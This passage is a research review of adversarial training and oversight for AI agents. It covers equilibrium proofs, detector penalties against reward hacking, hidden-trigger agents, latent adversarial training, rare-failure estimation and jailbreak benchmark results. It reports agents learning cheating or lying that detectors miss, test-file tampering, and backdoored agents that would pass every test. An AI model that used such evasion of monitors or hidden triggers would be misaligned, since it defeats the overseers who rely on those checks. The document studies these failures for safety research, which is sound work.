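Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium. The game penalises each player for moving away from its starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The result applies to policies that store a separate probability for every possible response to every prompt, which no neural network does. A single equilibrium gives training a definite target, but that equilibrium may not be perfectly safe.

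The KL cost is the reason. With a cost of weight β, the best policy has the form

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the starting model and R(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to prompt x. The exponential is never zero, so any answer that the starting model could give remains possible. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, and the safe answer earns one point more. The probability of the harmful answer then falls to about one in 200,000. Lowering β reduces it further, but also does less to keep the models writing normal language.

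### If the judge is wrong

In all of these proofs, "safe" means whatever the judge scores as safe. If the judge scores a certain kind of violation as safe, an agent at equilibrium may commit it in every episode.

A judge can be exact when every violation leaves a trace that a program can find. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking, a model can score without solving the problem only by altering one of the files used to check its work, so a simple program can catch every case by comparing the files before and after. Other violations, such as deception, may leave no such trace.

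When the judge is a model, developers cannot find its errors from the training record alone, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They study training in which an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. They compare two cases with the same checker, starting model and training algorithm. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The algorithm uses the checker's verdicts, not whether the answers are actually correct, so both cases produce the same records with the same probabilities. An alarm based on the record therefore goes off equally often whether or not there are errors.

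This is a problem even if developers know that errors exist. For any accepted answer, a monitor that reads only the record can be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases consistent with that record. No method that adjusts training using only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing correct answers, because a change that reduces errors in one case may reduce correct answers in another. The same reasoning applies to violations that a judge passes as clean.

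Average reward can rise while the agent's answers get worse. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of answers early in training, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it accepts 80%, and half of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, but the share of answers that are correct has fallen from 45% to 40%. Moya and colleagues also find that accepted errors can reinforce themselves, because the more common they become among accepted answers, the more they influence the next update.

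Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers and use the true labels to correct the training. If this correction outweighs the pressure from the checker's rewards, errors become less likely and correct answers more likely, at least for the current policy. The proof covers small, continuous updates, but the method also worked in a test with a language model.

Wen and colleagues use the same model as judge during training and, by default, in their later safety tests, so an error in that model could affect both. They also compare some of its verdicts with a different model's, which is a partial safeguard.

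### Situations the searcher cannot construct

An equilibrium covers only the situations the searcher can produce. If the delivery robot's simulator has no rain, then however long the robot trains there, it can reach a perfect equilibrium and still swing into traffic whenever the pavement is wet and blocked and the parcel is late.

Paulus and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. The KL penalty keeps their attacker close to readable language, which makes the search easier but leaves out attacks made of meaningless strings of characters. They suggest that a separate filter could catch those attacks because they look so unlike normal language. Their guarantee would therefore depend on the filter as well as the contest.

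A searcher may also never try a situation that it is able to produce. Wen and colleagues first trained their attacker on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, because an ordinary model often refused to write attacks. They report that what the attacker explores later depends heavily on this first stage and on the size of the model.

Constructed situations may also share some feature that real ones lack, such as simulated customers who never make typing errors. A policy that behaves well only when this feature is present would satisfy every condition of the equilibrium. The searcher could expose such a policy only after learning to produce situations that lack the feature.

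### Training that stops before equilibrium

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. Wen and colleagues say that finding an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models because there are too many possible prompts and answers. They approximate one by alternately training each player while the other is frozen.

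Taking turns in this way can get stuck in a cycle. Suppose the attacker finds a failure in situation A, and the correction causes a failure in situation B. The attacker moves to B, and the next correction brings back the failure in A. A defender that could behave well in both situations would end the cycle, but a neural network may keep undoing one correction with another. In Christiano's procedure, developers would notice this because the count of clean games would keep returning to zero. A run with a fixed length would end at some point in the cycle.

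The language-model experiments do have fixed lengths. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 training steps, and Paulus and colleagues after 1,000 steps or 48 hours, whichever came first. Neither rule depends on whether a player could still gain. Paulus and colleagues' trained attacker still succeeded against one of the finished defenders on 11.3% of a standard set of harmful requests when it had ten tries at each.

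It also matters whether the two players share a network. Liu and colleagues use a single model for both roles, which saves computing power. Wen and colleagues object that the roles then pull the same parameters in opposite directions, so they train two separate models.

Training that comes close to equilibrium still limits the probability of unsafe answers. Suppose the defender scores 0 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one, and neither player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy. The defender could score 0 by refusing every prompt, so its average score is at least −ε. The attacker could send any single prompt every time, so the defender's expected score on that prompt is at most ε below the average. The probability of an unsafe answer is therefore at most 2ε on every prompt.

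To keep that probability below one in a million, ε would have to be below one in two million. Developers can estimate ε by freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it, but a better attacker might gain more than that one did.

### When a penalty deters cheating

The theory of detectors is about incentives, because a detector does not search for situations. The agent stops cheating if honest work earns more reward on average, which depends on how often the detector catches cheating and how often it flags honest work by mistake.

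Suppose an agent earns 3 points for passing a programming test. Honest attempts pass 35% of the time, and cheating always passes. A detector catches a share d of the cheating, and any attempt it flags scores −3 instead of its usual reward. If the detector never flags honest work, the average rewards are

cheating: 3(1 − d) − 3d = 3 − 6d

honest work: 0.35 × 3 = 1.05

Cheating earns less on average than honest work once d exceeds 32.5%. If the detector also flags 5% of honest attempts, the average reward for honest work falls to 0.95 × 1.05 − 0.05 × 3, or about 0.85, and the threshold rises to about 36%. A detector that misses most cheating can therefore still deter it, as long as the agent cannot tell which attempts the detector will miss.

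If developers instead subtract a fixed penalty λ from whatever a flagged attempt earned, the condition is

λ(d − f) > g

where f is the share of honest attempts that the detector flags by mistake, and g is how much more cheating earns than honest work before any penalty. Here g is 3 − 1.05 = 1.95.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a penalty of this sort to train a small language model to write programs in an environment where it could replace the function that tested its work. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing, and lost 3 if the detector flagged it. With λ equal to 3, d must exceed f by at least 65 percentage points. This threshold is higher than the previous one because a detected cheat scores 0.5 points instead of −3.

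Some runs used artificial detectors, made by taking the correct verdicts and reversing some at random. With 10% reversed, d is 0.9 and f is 0.1, and the average reward is 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for honest work. With 30% reversed, it is 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honest work. A detector that makes both kinds of mistake equally often must be right more than 82.5% of the time for honest work to have the higher average reward.

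These averages obscure the incentive to cheat on the hardest problems. If the agent has no chance of solving a problem, honest work earns only the 0.5 points for code that compiles, or an average of 0.2 after penalties for false alarms. Cheating earns 0.8, so even the detector that is right 90% of the time does not deter it. Deterring cheating on these problems would require λ to be above 3.75. This may help explain why cheating emerged in fewer runs when Wong and colleagues included easier problems.

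*hacktrace* (2026), which tests detectors of cheating in code generation, describes the same difficulty. In some of its problems, no honest solution could pass the tests that the model saw. With a low penalty weight, cheating was still the best action available, because a cheating attempt that passed kept a reward of about 0.6 after the penalty, while a failed attempt got about −0.08.

### When the detection rate falls

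So far the calculation has treated d as fixed. In practice, d is an average over the kinds of cheating the agent currently uses, and training changes which kinds it uses.

To deter cheating, the detection rate must exceed the threshold for every form of cheating the agent can find, not only on average. Suppose 99% of an agent's cheating takes a form that the detector catches 90% of the time, and 1% takes a form that it catches only 10% of the time. The average detection rate is 89%, far above the 32.5% threshold in the example where flagged attempts score −3. The common form scores −2.4 points on average, so training makes it rarer. The rare form scores 2.4, against 1.05 for honest work, so training makes it more common. As it spreads, the average detection rate falls towards 10%.

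The artificial detectors avoided this problem because their errors were random, so the agent had no pattern to learn. Wong and colleagues found that real detectors with equal or higher accuracy before training did worse.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a similar incentive. An undetected lie scores 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a fixed fraction d of lies, lying scores 2 − 3d on average, so honesty should score higher when d is above one third. But the best policy is still to tell lies that the detector misses. Even at its strictest setting, the detector caught about 35% of lies before training, yet some of the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers.

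Other models became honest when the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was high enough. A high detection rate leaves few successful lies for training to reinforce. A high KL penalty discourages the agent from adopting forms of lying that were rare in the starting model, which helps only if that model was mostly honest.

A larger penalty cannot make up for a detector that has stopped working. If the detector flags cheating no more often than honest work, d − f is zero or negative, and no value of λ can satisfy the condition λ(d − f) > g.

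### Adjusting the penalty weight against the agent

In constrained reinforcement learning, developers look for the policy with the highest task reward that keeps the violation rate v within a limit b. When the penalty weight λ is a learned price that follows the violations, it acts as a second player. The agent chooses its policy to maximise

average task reward − λ(v − b)

and the second player chooses λ, which cannot be negative, to minimise the same quantity. An equilibrium is possible only when v is within the limit, because otherwise the second player could always gain by raising λ further.

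In the delivery robot's one dangerous situation, swinging into traffic earns 1 and waiting earns 0.6. Suppose every episode consists of this situation and b is 10%. The robot always swings out if λ is below 0.4 and always waits if λ is above 0.4. At equilibrium, λ is exactly 0.4 and the robot swings out 10% of the time. If b is zero, the robot always waits at equilibrium, and λ can be any value of at least 0.4.

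This second player controls only the size of the penalty and does not search for situations, so its guarantee covers only the average violation rate. In ordinary training, the dangerous situation comes up once in 10,000 runs, so a robot that swings out every time it faces this situation has a violation rate of 0.01%. This is well below a limit of 0.1%, so λ falls to zero.

Worst-case reliability would need a separate limit and a separate penalty weight for every situation. A searcher approximates this. If it chooses situation s with probability q(s) and each violation carries a penalty of λ, the agent faces a penalty weight of λq(s) in that situation. In this sense, adversarial search is a form of constrained reinforcement learning in which the searcher's choices determine how the penalty is distributed across situations.

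When a detector measures the violation rate, an agent that evades the detector also weakens the penalty. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the agent cheats in 20% of episodes. At first the detector catches 90% of the cheating and reports a rate of 18%, so λ rises. The agent then learns a form of cheating that the detector catches only 4% of the time. The reported rate drops to 0.8%, which is within the limit, and λ starts to fall even though the agent cheats as often as before.

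## How can the overseer find failures that are rare or cannot be staged?

When the overseer cannot create a dangerous situation, it can describe the situation and estimate how the agent would behave there. This works only if the overseer understands the agent well enough to predict its behaviour. The overseer can also alter the agent's internal state directly. When the situation can be created but is very rare, the overseer can concentrate its tests where failure looks likely, which works best when rare failures resemble more common ones.

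### Situations that are easy to recognise but hard to create

Christiano described an agent whose failure no searcher could stage. The agent misbehaves only when its input contains the two large primes whose product is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a public challenge. The agent could check the primes with a single multiplication, but nobody had found them when Hubinger wrote *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* in 2019. A searcher would have to factor RSA-2048 to trigger the misbehaviour, so the agent would pass every test. If somebody later published the primes, the agent could come across them in ordinary use and misbehave.

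Hubinger adds the example of an agent that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In 2019 nobody knew whether a proof existed, so an overseer could not have been sure that the trigger was possible.

Other situations are hard to create because they are complicated. For example, an agent that manages investments might behave differently in a banking crisis. An overseer can write a fake headline about a crisis, but a real crisis would produce thousands of consistent news stories, prices and messages, and the agent might respond only to the combination.

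Christiano argued in 2018 that some failures a searcher misses will always appear in the real world, because it is far more complex than any training procedure. He imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. At that rate, one searcher finds 24 failures in a year, and a thousand searchers find only 34. If ordinary use exposed failures at the same rate, a million copies of the agent deployed for ten years would encounter 48 failures, including 14 that the thousand searchers had missed.

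### Changing what the agent observes

In 2016, Christiano suggested changing the agent's observations so that the overseer could fake them more easily. One way is to filter out details that the overseer cannot reproduce. A filter that removed every long string of digits from the agent's input would keep the agent from seeing the factors of RSA-2048 in that form, so the trigger would not work.

Another way is to make the observations more abstract. A delivery robot could receive a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds instead of camera images. An overseer would struggle to produce a convincing video of a crowd leaving a stadium, but could easily write a list of 500 pedestrians and their movements.

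Both remedies have to stay in place during deployment, and both take information away from the agent. A robot that receives only positions and speeds may not detect that a pedestrian is carrying a white cane. Filters can also miss things, so one that looks for digits would let through a number written in words.

### Describing a situation instead of creating it

In relaxed adversarial training, the searcher can submit a pseudo-input, which is a description of a situation, instead of the situation itself. The overseer judges whether the agent would misbehave in situations that fit the description. For the RSA-2048 agent, the description could be "the input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048", which anyone can write without factoring the number.

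Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs:

- It must still be reasonably easy for an agent to behave acceptably on all of them.
- If the agent would misbehave on any of them, the searcher must be able to find one easily.

Allowing more descriptions makes the search easier but can make the agent's task impossible. For example, "an input that contains X" is a fair description, unlike "a set of inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone". The second description assumes the failure that the overseer is supposed to test for, so no agent could pass.

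In Christiano's version, the overseer gives a yes-or-no verdict on the description that the searcher chooses, and the agent gets a penalty if the verdict is yes. A far-fetched description therefore counts as much as an everyday one. Hubinger uses probabilities instead:

penalty = max over α of P(α) × P(U | α)

Here α is a description, P(α) is the probability that a situation in deployment fits it, and P(U | α) is the probability that the agent behaves unacceptably in a situation that fits it. The searcher looks for the description with the highest product of P(α) and P(U | α), and the overseer estimates both probabilities. Developers no longer have to exclude every unfair description, because one that will almost never apply has a P(α) close to zero.

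Suppose a delivery robot's searcher is considering two descriptions. "The pavement is wet" fits 30% of deliveries, and the robot misbehaves in 1% of those. "A police officer is directing traffic around a collapsed building" fits one delivery in a million, and the robot misbehaves in 90% of those. The products are

wet pavement: 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003

collapsed building: 0.000001 × 0.9 = 0.0000009

The penalty is 0.003, so training targets the robot's failures on wet pavements. The collapsed building does not affect the penalty until the failure rate on wet pavements falls below three in a million.

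This order makes sense if all violations are equally bad, since a million deliveries would include about 3,000 violations on wet pavements and about one beside a collapsed building. Hubinger notes that developers may care more about some violations than others, and could use expected harm instead of probability. If the violation beside the building were 10,000 times as harmful, its product would rise to 0.009 and would determine the penalty.

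### Why the penalty can understate the risk

The product P(α) × P(U | α) is the probability that a situation fits the description and the agent misbehaves in it. The total probability of misbehaviour also includes situations that do not fit:

P(U) = P(α) × P(U | α) + P(not α) × P(U | not α)

If the overseer's estimates are right, the penalty is never more than the total risk, because the last term cannot be negative. The two are equal only if the agent never misbehaves outside the chosen description. If one description covers most failures, the penalty is close to the total risk. But suppose an agent has 1,000 separate weaknesses, each with a probability of 0.00001. The total risk is 0.01, but a searcher that describes one weakness at a time produces a penalty of only 0.00001.

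A broader description would close the gap. "Any delivery" fits every situation, so its product is the total risk. But the overseer would then have to estimate the robot's overall failure rate with no indication of where to look. Hubinger considers removing the searcher and asking for this estimate directly, but would keep the searcher because a specific description gives the overseer something to check, and because the searcher can improve through training if it is rewarded for descriptions under which misbehaviour is likely.

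### The recursion problem

In Hubinger's design, the overseer is built from the agent, for example as a person who can consult it. This overseer proposes the descriptions, estimates the probabilities and decides what counts as unacceptable. The recursion problem is how to keep the overseer acceptable when the agent it is built from may not be. When consulted, an agent with a hidden trigger might give that trigger a probability of zero.

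Hubinger expects people to be an essential part of the overseer, at least early on. The overseer only has to handle the versions of the agent that training produces, so developers could build it from an older version that they trust. Suppose the agent needs at least 1,000 more training steps before it could deceive that overseer. Just before then, the overseer checks the latest version. If it finds unacceptable behaviour, it checks the version halfway back, then keeps halving the range that contains the change. About ten checks will find the step at which the behaviour appeared. Developers then retrain from just before that step in a way that avoids the behaviour.

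This works only if developers have a safe estimate of how many steps the agent needs. Halving the range also assumes that the behaviour persists once it appears.

### The oversight problem

Even an acceptable overseer may be unable to turn an unacceptable agent into an acceptable one, which Hubinger calls the oversight problem. Let ε be the highest probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment that developers will tolerate. The overseer can succeed if four conditions hold:

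1. When the overseer estimates that an agent's probability is below ε, it really is below ε.
2. For any agent whose probability is above ε, there is a description that would convince the overseer of this.
3. The searcher can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, an agent that the overseer is confident is below ε.

Accurate estimates require the overseer to know what deployment will be like and how the agent would respond to situations that nobody can create. Hubinger thinks this may be feasible because a trigger matters only if the agent can recognise it, and an overseer built from the agent should know what the agent can recognise. But teaching the agent more about how deployment differs from training could also help it misbehave only in deployment.

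Rejecting a bad agent is easier because the overseer can be uncertain by default. It does not have to be sure that the agent would misbehave, as long as the agent cannot convince it that it would behave well. This also makes the searcher's job easier, because it only has to find a moderately plausible way for the agent to fail.

This caution makes it harder to approve a good agent. Suppose ε is one in a million and the overseer assigns a 1% risk to any agent it does not understand. The overseer would reject even a perfectly safe agent until it had learned enough to lower that estimate by a factor of 10,000. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition, since it requires an agent that is safe, competitive and understandable. Developers could try to meet it by inspecting the trained network, rewarding transparency during training, or choosing a more interpretable architecture. Hubinger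 sees little chance for the approach if no such method works.

A commenter on Hubinger's essay worried that using the overseer's verdict as a penalty would teach the agent to look acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern, but replied that the check only has to work before the agent becomes deceptive. Until then, the agent will not be trying to fool the overseer, though it may come to fit the check's flaws by accident, a problem Hubinger thinks is solvable.

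### Proposing a trigger and checking for it

Another commenter objected that the searcher has a much harder job than the agent, because it has to propose a situation in which the agent would misbehave, while the agent only has to recognise that situation when it occurs. Proposing a solution is often far harder than checking one, just as factoring a number is harder than multiplying its factors. The agent might not even represent such situations before it encounters them.

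After discussing this with Hubinger, the commenter suggested that access to the agent's internals could narrow the gap. If the agent has already worked out when to misbehave, the searcher can look for that plan instead of guessing the trigger. In the RSA-2048 agent, the searcher might find a step that multiplies pairs of numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048. It could then describe the trigger without knowing the factors.

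The reply does not cover an agent that has no such plan yet. Hubinger describes an agent that behaves well only because it has not thought long enough, or lacks the information, to find a better strategy by its own standards. Inspecting its current plans might reveal nothing wrong, so the overseer would have to predict what the agent would conclude later.

### Altering the agent's internal state

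Christiano suggested in 2018 that the searcher could control part of the agent's internal computation as well as its inputs. If the searcher found the step where the agent checks for the factors of RSA-2048, it could set the result to "yes" and see what the agent did next. The searcher would need limits, because with complete control it could make any agent do anything.

Latent adversarial training puts this idea into practice by altering the agent's activations. If f is the part of the network that turns an input x into activations, and g is the part that turns activations into an output, the altered network computes

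g(f(x) + δ)

The searcher chooses the alteration δ, and training teaches the network to behave well despite it. The searcher does not need to know which input, if any, would produce the same activations. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used the method to remove trojans, which are planted behaviours set off by a hidden trigger, without using the triggers themselves. It also used the method against kinds of attack that were absent from training, which ordinary adversarial training handles poorly. The intermediate layers process abstract features (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, 2025), so a change there may cause a failure that developers have no example of.

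*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version aimed at specific behaviour. Each training example has a prompt, a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. The searcher tries to maximise, and the network to minimise,

L(y) − L(ỹ)

where L is a loss that is high when the altered network gives an answer a low probability. The searcher therefore looks for a δ that makes the harmful answer likely and the harmless one unlikely, and training then pushes the probabilities the other way. The searcher gets 16 steps to improve each δ, whose length must stay below 6.

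This limit has to balance Christiano's two requirements for pseudo-inputs. If it is too low, the searcher may not be able to imitate the effect of a real trigger. If it is too high, the network has to behave well in internal states that no real input could cause, which may make it worse at its task. Developers also have to supply examples of the harmful answers, so this version can handle an unknown trigger but not an unknown behaviour.

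*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random alterations to the activations in selected layers instead of searching for the worst alteration. The model trains for only 20 steps to give its original answer despite the alteration, and the researchers then blend it with the original model to preserve its general abilities. Random alterations take little compute, but they are unlikely to imitate a specific trigger. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a random alteration typically has about 1/64 of its length in any given direction, whereas a search can put all of it in the direction that matters.

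### Automated investigators

An investigator agent is a language model that looks for hidden behaviours in another model by talking to it and using tools, some of which may inspect its internals. *AuditBench* (2026) tests these investigators on 56 models with planted behaviours, so the researchers know what there is to find. To check that the planted behaviours are present, an automated system writes 50 scenarios to bring out each one, and a language model scores the responses. This is easier than the investigator's task because the system is told which behaviour to look for.

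*AuditBench* found that a tool can produce accurate hypotheses about a hidden behaviour and still not help an investigator, because the investigator may not use it effectively. Access to a model's internals therefore narrows the gap between proposing a failure and checking it only if the investigator can interpret the evidence.

### Predicting failures from weaker agents

Many rare failures occur in situations that a simulator can easily produce, but it is difficult to choose which ones to try. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues chose situations using a model trained on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. For each test, they drew a new batch of random starting conditions and ran the agent only in the one with the highest predicted risk. Using a new batch each time kept the search from repeatedly returning to one situation whose risk the model had overestimated.

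The number of episodes needed typically fell about 200-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The reduction in time was smaller, at 27-fold and 61-fold, mainly because the prediction model took time to train. For the humanoid, random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training.

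If an earlier version fails 100 times as often as the final agent in the same kinds of situation, the prediction model can learn to recognise those situations about 100 times faster. Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the situations that had caused failures during training. This method took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the humanoid, and it found none for one agent. An agent can learn to handle the particular cases it trained on and still fail in others.

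Finding a failure does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the searcher chose the situation. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure by the situation's natural probability divided by the probability that the searcher chose it. Suppose a delivery robot meets a dangerous situation once in 10,000 ordinary runs, and the searcher chooses that situation in half of its tests. Each failure there counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a failure. If 1,000 tests produce five failures, all in that situation, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in a million runs. Ordinary testing would need several million runs to measure a rate that low.

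The most precise estimate comes from choosing each situation x with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) × √f(x)

where p(x) is its natural probability and f(x) is the agent's probability of failing in it. A situation with a 4% chance of failure therefore gets twice as many tests, relative to its natural frequency, as one with a 1% chance. With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes for a 95% chance of an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000.

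They also used these estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank them, while the guided method selected a version that was more than three times as reliable. But the estimate will usually be too low if the prediction model overlooks a type of failure. An agent that developed a new type of failure late in training would be especially hard to assess.

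### Rare failures in language models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail only rarely even when the prompt stays the same. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

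These figures are reliable only if the judge is very accurate. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave one. The lower result for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for Olmo's answers.

To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model. They take the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing. They then use importance sampling to correct for the change. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in ten million under the original model and one in a thousand under the unsafe version, it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

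The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. It can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, where ordinary sampling would usually find no failures. But it works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original, as the earlier agents had to in the driving and humanoid tests. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording was not an attack, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk from others.

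Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate even lower probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by searching through activations instead of prompts. They estimate how often a small model would output a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. Their method splits this rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes slightly changed copies of them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. If one in ten activations passes each of six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

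Uesato and colleagues had rejected methods of this kind because a crash is a yes-or-no outcome, which does not show how close an episode without a crash came to having one. Language models give every possible token a numerical score, so a near miss is easy to measure. To use the method on a forbidden behaviour that unfolds over a long transcript, an overseer would need a similar measure of how close the agent came to that behaviour.

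In Parulekar and Liu's tests, searches through prompts often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Their method avoids many of these failures, but it relies on an approximation of the model's normal activations that may be wrong. An older method that also uses activations tends to overestimate rare risks. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than the older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. The older method could do better when underestimates counted much more, as they would for a strict ban.

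Developers can also forecast rare failures from a small set of ordinary queries. The m/(n + m + 1) estimate uses only the number of clean episodes, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, even when that probability is very small. It then tracks how the highest probabilities grow as the set gets larger, and extrapolates to the number of queries expected in deployment. When it used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk for 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of queries, and they work only if the riskiest queries in the small set give some indication of the riskiest in deployment. They would fail for an agent that waited for the factors of RSA-2048 before misbehaving, because every query without the factors would have the same low risk.

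## Do agents trained against a searching overseer become reliable?

Training against a searching overseer makes failures harder to find, but new attacks could still defeat the agents in all of the main experiments. Chat models trained alongside an attacker resist many attack methods that were not used in training, but in three of the four main studies, at least one such method succeeds on a quarter or more of harmful requests. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, still lost to newly trained opponents after nine rounds of attack and correction.

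### People against an injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports an early test that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran in 2022. The task was to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one sentence in which nobody gets hurt. One language model wrote candidate sentences, and a much smaller model, the filter, rejected any that seemed likely to contain an injury. The system failed when the filter accepted a sentence in which someone was hurt. Redwood trained only the filter, using labelled examples instead of reinforcement learning. The study therefore tests whether searching for failures and correcting them works, but not how an agent responds when violations bring reward.

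Paid contractors searched for failures, and other contractors judged whether each sentence described an injury. In the first round, the searchers wrote examples by hand. Redwood then used the language model GPT-3 to reword those examples. For the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Redwood retrained the filter after each round and kept the total number of training examples constant, so any improvement had to come from better examples rather than more of them.

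With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original filter and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes, although the second could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 67. The failures they found also became somewhat milder. Attacks that beat the final filter worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that most of the remaining failures had been there from the start.

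Doubling the search time is a modest gain for a system that must never fail, since anyone willing to spend half an hour could still expect to find a failure. On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Of about 100,000 new examples, 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the filter missed two or three of them, including the version trained without it. Much of this reliability came from a very strict threshold, which also made the filter reject about a quarter of harmless sentences. Those rejections mattered little because the other model could write another sentence.

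Redwood's researchers later wrote that their first public account had been too positive. They had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, but fell well short. One of them took about 40 minutes to find a blatant failure in the final filter using the tool. They suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

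Redwood's researchers also saw faults in their own procedure. They told contractors to get the filter's score as low as possible, so contractors mostly described borderline injuries, and the filter had few blatant ones to learn from. Redwood updated the filter only once while contractors were using the final tool, so contractors could repeat any trick that worked. The filter was also too small to learn much from a few thousand difficult examples. For these reasons, the researchers did not regard the result as evidence that adversarial training cannot work.

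### Attackers and defenders that learn together

Later experiments replace the contractors with a language model that learns to disguise harmful requests while a chat model learns to answer them safely. The chat models in the four main studies, from 2025 and 2026, have 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The table compares the four designs. Its last column gives the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewording a request in response to the target's answers. None of the studies used PAIR in training. The target is always the chat model Qwen2.5-7B, before and after adversarial training.

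| Study | Networks | When the two roles learn | Judge in training | PAIR success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One, shared | Together | Safety classifier | 30.5%, 18.5% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Two | Together | Language model that compares answers | 45.0%, 7.2% |
| *Be Your Own Red Teamer* | One, shared | Together | Language model that scores answers | 80.4%, 2.4% |
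| Wen and colleagues | Two | In turn | Safety classifier | 44.4%, 25.3% |

The attack success rate fell in every study, but the final figures cannot be used to rank the methods. The "before" figures describe the same attack on the same model, yet they range from 30.5% to 80.4%, so the tests must differ. For example, PAIR succeeded against the defender that Liu and colleagues trained 18.5% of the time in their own test, 31.9% in a test by Wen and colleagues, and 37.2% in one by Paulus and colleagues.

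The gains probably reflect more than learning to satisfy the training judge. Liu and colleagues used separate judges to score PAIR and two other adaptive attacks, and the attacks' success rates still fell. They also trained one defender with a different safety classifier and scored it with their usual one, and it still improved.

Defenders improve much more against some kinds of attack than others. The Llama model that Paulus and colleagues trained gave harmful answers to at most 7.4% of the requests in three standard sets of attacks, down from between 25% and 59%. On a fourth set, of older role-playing prompts written by people, the rate fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. An attack that uses the model's parameters to find effective strings of characters succeeded about a quarter of the time against each of their two defenders. This result is less surprising because they had limited their own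 attacker to readable language.

Wen and colleagues tried five outside attack methods on their trained Qwen model, and these succeeded on 11% to 55% of requests. The most successful method builds up its own collection of strategies over time, and its success rate fell only from 75.0% to 54.7%. Wen and colleagues also matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Their attacker improved early on but then had increasing difficulty finding attacks that worked, which they describe as reaching an equilibrium. The outside attacks suggest that many failures remained when their attacker stopped finding them.

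*Be Your Own Red Teamer* reports the lowest attack success rates, between 1.3% and 8.8% across six kinds of attack on four models. Its distinctive feature is a store of prompts that the defender has answered harmfully. Training returns most often to prompts that the defender still handles badly or has rarely practised, and a prompt leaves the store once the defender handles it well. This should help prevent one correction from undoing another. Without the store, success rates against the Qwen model rose from 1.3–3.0% to 4.3–5.8%. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because the paper gives both 5.1% and 10.1% for what appears to be the same attack on the same trained model.

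### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

Training a second model to attack is worthwhile only if it works better than using a fixed collection of attacks. Three of the studies compared the two, and their results conflict.

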